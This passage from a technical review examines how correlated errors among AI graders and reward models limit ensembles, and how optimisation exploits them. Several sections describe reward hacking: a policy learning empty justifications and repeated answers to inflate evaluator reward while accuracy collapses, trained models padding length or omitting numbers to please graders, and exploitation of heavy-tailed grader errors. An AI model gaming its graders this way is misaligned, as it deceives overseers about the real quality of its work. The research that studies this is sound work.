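| Linear pool, multiplicative pool, log-sigmoid conjunction | yes | yes | yes |
| Any rule with a fixed probability threshold | yes | yes | yes, after pooling |

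The table lists what each rule needs for its result to have the intended meaning. Miscalibrated probabilities can still rank responses well. The variance penalty also needs disagreement among the reward models to track real error, as Hahami and colleagues stress.

A developer can check for a shared zero without any labels by scoring a few dozen responses to each of many prompts with every grader and recording which grader gives each response its lowest score. Among five similar graders, each should give the lowest score about a fifth of the time, and the lowest scorer should vary between responses to the same prompt. If one grader gives nearly all the lowest scores for one prompt and a different grader does so for the next, the minimum mostly reflects constant offsets between the graders. To measure how much this matters, the developer can subtract each grader's average for the prompt and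 count how often the winning response changes.

We can check each grader's unit by fitting a logistic regression to labelled comparisons, predicting which response people preferred from the difference between the grader's two scores. A slope of 1 means that the score differences behave like log-odds, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are twice the log-odds. If every grader has a slope of 0.5, the graders share a unit and their mean score ranks responses sensibly, although none of them is calibrated.

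Errors can cancel and still give a slope of 1, so a test of calibration should also compare forecasts with outcomes bin by bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) enters each pair twice, once in each order with the opposite label, so that the result doesn't depend on which response came first. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure sharpness, so the developer should also check the Brier or logarithmic score. Precise estimates require many labels. With 100 comparisons in a bin where people agree with the grader 80% of the time, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the test can't reliably tell 80% from 85%.

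For graders used in training, the labelled comparisons should include responses from the partly trained policy, and the developer should repeat the test as training proceeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* states a corresponding condition for a search that reacts to earlier scores. Its guarantees hold only if the errors stay centred on zero and bounded in spread, given the search's full history so far.

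## How far graders share their errors, and whether weights can correct for it

Graders that share a scale and are well calibrated can still overrate the same responses. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between graders, so a large ensemble can still be inaccurate. This is the main argument for thinking that the choice of graders matters more than the rule for combining them.

### The effective number of graders

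Let each of m graders make errors with variance σ², and let any two graders' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

Var(mean error) = σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

The average of k independent graders would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of graders*:

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

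As m grows, k approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Clemen and Winkler published the same limit for dependent experts in 1985.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 21 graders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.20 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Three graders with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as nine with a correlation of 0.4.

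The formula uses ρ, the correlation between the graders' errors, not between their scores. Two excellent graders give similar scores because both track quality, and this agreement does no harm. Measuring ρ therefore requires outside evidence of which responses are good.

When some graders are more accurate than others, the effective number of graders, k, is the average error variance divided by the variance of the mean error. A single grader beats the plain average of the graders' scores if its error variance is less than 1/k of the average error variance. With 2.2 effective graders, that threshold is 45%.

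### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these quantities for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. A second dataset repeated the task with other sentences. In a third, the judges chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and a fourth used response pairs from RewardBench.

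Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with a simulation in which the nine judges voted independently. For the datasets with human labels, the simulation used each judge's own error rates, estimated separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot.

| | Sentences (MNLI) | Sentences (SNLI) | Hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | Responses (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
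| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction on the three datasets with human labels, and 7 points short on RewardBench. It beat its best member only once, by 0.2 points. Weak judges can make a vote less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent, but they don't explain the shortfall, because the simulation used the same judges' accuracies.

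On the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the correlation. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

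Some of these errors are debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 35% of people, on average, had chosen the panel's answer. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. I would give this comparison little weight. Kohli draws ten labels per item from the pooled human labels instead of following particular people. More importantly, the human majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake counts as correct if most people make it, but not if most language models do.

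A larger panel was equivalent to a similar number of independent judges but gave a better result. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to judge whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as a colour. Error correlation averaged 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet their majority vote scored 95.2%, against 92.1% for the best single judge.

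The test favours the panel because reference labels that matched the panel's majority, 89% of the total, were not reviewed. An expert audit of 400 of these unreviewed labels implies that about 2.4% are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's score by roughly 2 points and could raise or lower the best judge's score.

### Why models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

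Models from the same developer agreed more, but accuracy often mattered more than a shared developer. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with 2.2 points more agreement, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, using a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using models with different architectures may not be enough to avoid it either.

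Kohli's data support the same conclusion. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking the best judge from each of the seven developers gave an effective number of 1.93, below the 2.09 of an average seven-judge subset. Picking the most accurate judge from each developer may therefore produce more shared error than picking seven judges at random.

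Multiple-choice mistakes are only indirect evidence about graders, but Goel and colleagues also tested nine models as judges. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. If the policy resembles all the graders, they may all overrate it for the same reason.

The correlation is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about events. It suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architectures as causes. At a correlation of 0.78, three forecasters would be worth 1.17 independent ones.

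That figure exaggerates the problem, because each error is the difference between a stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. On a fair coin toss, three perfect forecasters would all give heads a probability of 0.5 and miss the outcome by the same 0.5, so their errors would be perfectly correlated even though none of them had made a mistake.

### When every grader fails at once

Even accurate correlations between pairs of graders are not enough to work out how often all the graders fail together. For example, three graders might each err on half of a set of hard questions, with no correlation between the errors of any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail on one question in eight. If the third errs exactly when only one of the other two does, they never all fail. If it errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three fail on one question in four.

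Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and measures how much it matters. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. An effective number based on correlations can therefore make a panel look safer than it is. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

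A rule that must return one of the models' answers fails whenever all the answers are wrong, so the rate of joint failure limits its accuracy. Combining graders has a similar limit. If every grader scores the worse of two responses higher, and their scores use the same zero and unit, the mean, the median and the minimum all choose the worse response.

### What disagreement leaves out

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separates shared error from individual error. Write each grader's error on a response as c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every grader and the individual parts uⱼ are independent of c and of each other. Let disagreement be the variance of the scores across the graders. Then

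Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/m,

expected disagreement = (m − 1)/m × Var(u).

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the spread unchanged, so c drops out of the second formula. Averaging shrinks only the individual part. The table compares two ensembles of five graders.

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ensemble | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
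| Second ensemble | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The second ensemble agrees ten times as closely, and its average is much less accurate.

A variance penalty therefore targets individual errors, which averaging already reduces. It can still help if shared and individual errors tend to be large on the same responses, as they may be on unfamiliar ones. The formulas exclude this possibility because they assume that shared and individual errors are independent.

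The scores alone can't reveal c. Each score is the response's true quality plus the grader's error. For any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, adding h to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every grader's error leaves every score unchanged.

For example, graders might score answers written as lists one point higher than answers written as prose. Lists may really be a point better, or the two may be equally good and every grader overrates lists. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer cannot calculate from them which is true, even after adding more graders with the same preference.

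### Two anchors instead of one

Distinguishing the two cases requires an *anchor*, an outside measurement of quality such as a human label or a stronger grader's score. But noise in the anchor looks exactly like shared error. If the anchor is η too high on a response, every grader appears to have scored it η too low. This adds Var(η) to each grader's error variance and to each covariance between graders' errors.

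Suppose five graders have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, which makes them worth 2.78 independent graders. Measured against an anchor with a noise variance of 0.5, they appear to have a correlation of 0.47 and to be worth only 1.74. Noise also inflates the correlations between forecasting errors, since a 0-or-1 outcome is a very noisy measurement of a probability. Kohli's correlations may also be somewhat too high, because one wrong label makes every correct judge look mistaken.

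The remedy in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* uses two anchors. The developer measures one grader's error against the first anchor and another's against the second, then takes the covariance between them:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) − Cov(eⱼ, η₂) − Cov(η₁, eₖ) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors, the last three terms vanish and the true covariance remains.

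The method depends on that premise, and the most worrying violation is hard to notice. If both anchors overrate lists as much as the graders do, the bias cancels out of every measured error, and the method detects no shared error. Two more language models would therefore make poor anchors. The paper suggests pairing an exact check, such as a program that verifies the answer, with a held-out judge.

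The evidence for the method is thin so far. It recovered the true covariance in simulations designed to satisfy its premise. On real tasks, two learned anchors from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Developers most need an anchor for open-ended prompts, because no exact check exists. Two separate groups of human raters may be a better choice there, although the method would count any taste the groups share as quality.

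### A larger ensemble with the same bias

Reward models that differ only in their random seed can share an error even when they are independent draws from one training process, because the process itself is biased. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that when a policy is trained with a KL penalty on an ensemble's mean score, its true reward approaches a limit as the ensemble grows. That limit is the true reward of a policy trained the same way on the average score from infinitely many reward-model training runs.

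The proof has two steps. The first bounds the difference in true reward between two optimal policies by a constant times the typical difference between the scores they optimise. The second shows that this bound halves when the ensemble quadruples, because an average of m independent draws typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√m. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best one possible if r̄ equals the true reward, and otherwise the one that is optimal for the biased r̄.

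Suppose a prose answer is truly 0.1 points better than a list, but training makes reward models overrate lists by 0.3 points on average. If beta is 0.1 and the starting policy is equally likely to write either, a policy optimized for the true reward would write lists 27% of the time. A policy optimized for the average score of a very large ensemble would write them 88% of the time.

The theorem is more useful for the limit it identifies than for choosing an ensemble size. In the worst case, the constant in its bound grows exponentially as beta shrinks. With scores between −1 and 1 and beta at 0.1, the constant could be in the billions, so the bound is of little use for an ensemble of five.

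### Minimum-variance weights

If graders share errors unequally, unequal weights might help. The standard finance formula for weighting a portfolio of correlated assets applies directly. If Σ is the matrix of the graders' error variances and covariances, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones.

If three graders have equal error variances of 1, and the errors of two correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.2 with the third's, the best weights are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47. These weights reduce the variance of the combined error from 0.600 under equal weights to 0.573. This 4% gain assumes that the developer knows the correlations exactly. Errors in estimating the weights can easily erase it, as the forecast combination puzzle suggests.

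Weights that sum to one can't reduce an error that all graders share equally. If each grader's error is a shared part c plus an individual part, the combined error is c plus the weighted average of the individual parts.

Weights can cancel a shared error if some graders have more of it than others. Suppose one grader overrates long responses by 2 points and another by 1. Weights of −1 and 2 remove the bias, but they multiply the variance of independent noise by ten compared with equal weights. The negative weight also means that a lower score from the first grader raises the combined score, even when the response deserves the lower score. Restricting the weights to positive values avoids this, but then some of the bias always remains.

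Kohli tested three methods: minimum-variance weights, weights based on each judge's measured accuracy, and a method published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 that doesn't require known correct answers. The Dawid-Skene method starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats the process. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy compared with a majority vote, in points.

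| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy weights | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minimum-variance weights | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Gap to independent judges | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

Kohli concludes that established methods close at most 11% of the gap. That figure excludes minimum-variance weights, which closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. The Dawid-Skene method assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer. When several judges make the same mistakes, their agreement can raise the method's estimates of their accuracy and so give them more weight.

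The conclusion that the judges are the problem, not the method, seems too strong. Putting all the weight on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and by Kohli's figures it closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding the best judge requires labels, but so do accuracy weights and minimum-variance weights. Closing the whole gap is also a demanding standard, since no method can recover information that the nine votes don't contain.

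### Modelling the shared error

A more ambitious method, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), tries to estimate the shared error and remove it. It assumes that a few hidden factors drive all the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders such as length. The method estimates these factors from how the judges' scores vary together, allowing for direct links between particular judges. By default, it treats the factor that produces the strongest shared variation as quality.

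Zhao and colleagues tested it with 11 to 20 small judges on twelve datasets. Their headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote on the most favourable dataset. Compared with the plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%. Across the six datasets with numerical scores, it averaged 17%.

The other six datasets had yes/no answers or preferences. The version of the method designed for such data beat both the plain average and Dawid-Skene on all six, and raised accuracy on summaries from 68% to 81%. The version designed for numerical scores did worse than the plain average on three of the six.

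These gains are much larger than any in Kohli's tests, so modelling shared error can be worthwhile. They are consistent with the argument about lists and prose, because the method adds an assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality. If length affected the judges' scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality and correct for quality as a bias. Zhao and colleagues also offer the option of using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor. That seems much safer for graders that a policy will optimise against, because optimisation can produce responses that differ more in what the graders overrate than in quality.

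A direct comparison in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* found no clear winner. It used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum, variance penalty or minimum-variance weights | 10.8% |

The mean and the rules in the last row differ by a single problem. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, but every rule chose a wrong answer on most of those. This is a weak test because the model that wrote the answers was very small and rarely solved anything. An ensemble of five still beat an average single judge by 2.8 points.

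### Adding a grader that errs differently

Changing the graders can help more than reweighting similar ones. Suppose we have nine graders with an error correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's main test, and add a tenth that is equally accurate.

| Ensemble | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Nine graders | 2.18 |
| Plus one with the same correlation, equal weights | 2.22 |
| Plus an independent one, equal weights | 2.63 |
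| Plus an independent one, with 31% of the weight | 3.18 |

Before rounding, the independent grader adds more than 13 times as much as the similar one under equal weights. Weighting it properly more than doubles that gain, so the choice of weights begins to matter once the graders differ. An independent tenth grader can be less accurate than the others and still improve this average under equal weights, as long as its error variance is less than 8.7 times that of any one of them.

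Real graders are at best partly independent. Scarinci and colleagues found that three different models with one prompt each scored 91.8% on average, while one model with three prompts scored 89.9%. Where the task allows it, running code or checking an answer with a program should produce errors less like a language model's.

A developer can test a candidate grader by measuring how strongly its errors correlate with the current ensemble's on labelled responses. In Kohli's data, the estimated effective number settled after about 200 to 300 items. Low correlation alone isn't a reason to add a grader. On yes/no questions, a grader that scores at random makes errors uncorrelated with those of the other graders, but its scores carry no information about quality.

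## What happens when a model is optimised against the combined score

When a developer uses a combined score to choose responses, the score's errors affect which responses users receive. Best-of-n and training both select for high scores, so they favour responses that the combined reward overrates. Forecasting has no close counterpart to this, because someone else chooses the questions, and a pool's overconfidence on some of them doesn't lead to more questions of that kind.

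### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a person must choose among three options that are all worth exactly zero, and has an unbiased estimate of each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the person expects 0.85 from the chosen option and gets nothing. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name *optimizer's curse* to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The curse needs no bias in the estimates:

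1. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option.
2. The truly best option's estimate equals its true value on average.
3. That true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

On average, then, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value. The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, but the reduction is smaller than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported. With 64 equally good candidates, the average disappointment would be 2.34.

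Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how good the options tend to be. For normal quality with mean μ and variance Q, and independent normal noise with variance v, the expected quality uses the same factor as the toy case of Gao and colleagues:

μ + Q / (Q + v) × (score − μ).

*Shrinkage* pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls noisier scores further. A response's shrunken score is the quality to expect given its original score. The other candidates' scores add no information about that quality, so the winning response's shrunken score is still right on average.

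Shrinkage can change which response best-of-n picks only if some scores are noisier than others, because equally noisy scores keep their order. Suppose μ is 0 and Q is 1. An unusual response's score of 2, with a noise variance of 1, shrinks to 1.0, while a conventional response's score of 1.5, with a noise variance of 0.25, shrinks to 1.2, so best-of-n picks the conventional response. A variance penalty could also favour the conventional response, but it would lower a score of −2 with a noise variance of 1, whereas shrinkage raises that score to −1.

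To shrink the combined score correctly, a developer needs the full variance of its error, v, but disagreement between graders reflects only the errors they don't share. In one of the previous section's ensembles of five, the shared error had a variance of 0.90 and each grader's individual error had a variance of 0.10. A developer who estimated v from disagreement alone would get 0.10/5 = 0.02 and multiply scores by 0.98. The true v is 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, so the right factor is 0.52.

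If a grader's score equals the expected quality at every score level, its scores need no further shrinking. Best-of-n and the ideal policy under a KL penalty both favour responses by score alone, so they don't change the average quality at each score level. In principle, neither method can overoptimise a grader that is calibrated in this way for every prompt. But calibration is hard to check at the top of the scale. Best-of-10,000 typically takes its winner from about the top 0.01% of scores, and a calibration set of 1,000 responses will usually contain none of those. Real training can also come to favour some responses over others with the same score, as in the earlier example of lists and prose.

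### A limit on how far search can mislead

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on the *overstatement*, which is the winner's combined score minus its true quality. For best-of-n,

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2 v log n),

where b is the graders' average offset on that prompt and v is the error variance of the combined score. The proof assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v:

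1. Apart from the offset, the winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the n candidates.
2. For any s > 0, exp(s × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(s × error) over all the candidates. The assumption about tails limits the average of each term to exp(s²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms, the largest error is on average at most log(n)/s + sv/2.
4. Setting s to √(2 log n / v) makes this as small as possible and gives √(2 v log n).

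The table applies the limit to best-of-64, assuming no offset and grader errors with a variance of 1. Kohli measured the correlation of 0.39 for nine language-model judges. The last two columns also assume that quality has a variance of 1 and that all variables are normally distributed.

| | Limit on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Actual gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 2.88 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
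| Nine graders, correlation 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.89 | 1.94 |
| Nine independent graders | 0.96 | 0.25 | 2.22 |

Nine correlated graders cut the actual overstatement almost in half but raise the gain in quality by only 17%. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not bring the limit below 1.80. The benefit looks larger when measured by how many candidates the developer can search. An ensemble worth k independent graders has the same limit with nᵏ candidates as one grader has with n, so with these nine the developer could search about 8,800 candidates before reaching the limit for a single grader with 64.

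The theorem also limits how much quality the search loses relative to the best available candidate. The offset cancels in this comparison, and the limit is 2√(2 v log n). This second limit is very loose. In simulations of 120 settings, the average loss never exceeded 12% of it, while the average overstatement reached 56% of its limit.

Afrin and Shihab then tested real reward models, with a held-out reward model standing in for true quality. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. When picking the best of 32 responses, using these four instead of one cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss compared with the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. This agrees with the pattern in the table, but the comparison can't separate the effect of using more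 reward models from the effect of which ones were chosen.

Their test on school mathematics avoids that problem by trying all 31 combinations of five judges. The full ensemble overstated its winners by 0.107 less than single judges did on average. The combining rules had chosen almost equally many correct answers, but they differed more in overstatement. Every other rule except minimum-variance weights overstated its winners more than the plain mean did. An attempt to turn the theory into a guarantee for these judges failed for lack of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was no tighter than the range of the scores, and a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

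### Where the true reward turns down

Stronger search always helps in the toy case of normal, independent errors, but Gao and colleagues found that real reward models do worse. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fit the gold reward well:

- for best-of-n, d × (a − c × d);
- for reinforcement learning, d × (a − c × log d).

The constants a and c depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Halving c doubles the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several rather than deriving them, but the best-of-n form, which they chose using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*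 (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in a to selection on noise, as in the optimizer's curse. They attribute c mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. If they are right, averaging several reward models should raise a, because it reduces the noise specific to each model. It should lower c only if the models extrapolate differently.

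The larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, changing where training ended on the curve without raising it. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings, and that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately.

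More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, a policy that learns about quality only through M comparisons, and stays within a KL divergence of K, cannot gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit applies however the developer uses the comparisons, so it also covers every ensemble trained on them and every combining rule. The model treats each response's quality as independent of the others', which ignores what a reward model can infer about responses nobody compared. Still, in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. That quantity grows by only 40% over the whole range. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain,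 but the practical advice is similar. Ten times as many comparisons justify a KL budget only about 2.3 larger.

### Twenty-five reward models

In a 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of ensembles under optimisation. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, also with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogues, and writing news summaries consistent with the source.

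The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. The table shows the average scores of summaries that one of the largest reward models chose as the best of 64.

| Scored by | Average score |
|---|---|
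| The reward model that chose them | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 2.63 |
| Models with different pretraining | 2.35 |
| Average before selection | 0.67 |

When a reward model chooses the best of 64 summaries, 24% of the apparent gain disappears if models with different pretraining score the choice. Scoring with models that share its pretraining reveals less than half of that shortfall, so such models are a poor check on one another. Two models with different pretraining chose the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

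On summaries, the mean of five models had a win rate of 90.0% with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single model. On dialogue, the mean with shared pretraining reached 80.5%, again between the other two. Differences between the combining rules were generally small. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall, and the cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for smaller reward models on summaries, where individual models may err more.

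Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, and the reward measured by the evaluators sometimes fell even as the score used for training rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of separately pretrained ones. The decline was larger when measured by PaLM 2, the outside judge, than by the evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

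No ensemble prevented the errors that all its members shared. Besides the overuse of lists in dialogue, training on an ensemble doubled the length of both Reddit summaries and the passages they copied. Models trained to keep news summaries consistent with their sources wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary that states less is less likely to contradict its source. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

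### Why the two early studies disagree

Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles, with a small KL penalty, could eliminate overoptimisation, and that cautious rules could do better than the mean. Part of their disagreement with Eisenstein and colleagues comes from the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model, which can't reveal errors that the graders learned from it. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and looked for such errors directly.

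The amount of search also differed. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2, while Coste and colleagues went up to 8.4. In their experiments, the mean lost ground only late in the search and only with noisy labels, which is consistent with the best-of-64 results.

The studies used different stopping rules for reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues tracked the reward during a run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. A policy measured partway through training may not yet produce the responses that exploit the whole ensemble. These differences are enough to explain the disagreement, so neither study need be mistaken. For real human preferences, the less optimistic study is the better guide.

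### Four evaluators with a weakness in common

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without giving it the answers. For each solution, they asked an evaluator model whether the answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost matching the accuracy achieved by training on the true answers.

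With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications, such as declaring its answer the only logical conclusion, and to repeat the answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the model being trained, plus frozen copies of three models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but the reward still rose while accuracy fell, because the model had learned templates that received high scores from most of the evaluators.

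This result is more informative because the rule failed despite being considerably more conservative than a mean of raw scores. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so no single evaluator could push a response through with extreme praise, and one firm objection lowers the average sharply. If all four evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99, the average log-probability is −0.01. If one of them gives 0.01 instead, the average falls to −1.16. However, the training objective had no KL penalty, and one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so the ensemble was weaker than four independent graders would have been.

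Outside information helped more than extra evaluators did. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly. The policy apparently couldn't distinguish these problems from the rest, so a template that worked only on the rest no longer reliably earned reward.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead combined graders inside a single model by training a reward model with eight parallel sub-networks per layer, then averaging their weights into one ordinary network. In PPO training with a small KL penalty, versions trained with four or six of the specialised sub-networks active generally reached higher gold scores than four separate reward models combined by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. But the merged model's gold score also fell after peaking. The gold model was trained on the same preference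 data as the graders, so it may have missed errors they all shared.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The search limit depends on the assumption that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A distribution in which this chance falls as 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

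A KL penalty controls light-tailed errors but not heavy-tailed ones. If a grader's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², an error above one million occurs once in a trillion responses under the starting policy. A policy that raises this rate to once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before increases its average score by at least 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.00015. Users would notice almost no change in quality, because all but one response in 100,000 would be the same as before. If the errors were normal with variance 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

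Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, if the score is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. But if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They prove a similar contrast for selecting responses that score above a threshold. When the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the selected responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. Quality can therefore peak and then decline even when errors are independent of it, although in that case it doesn't fall below its starting level.

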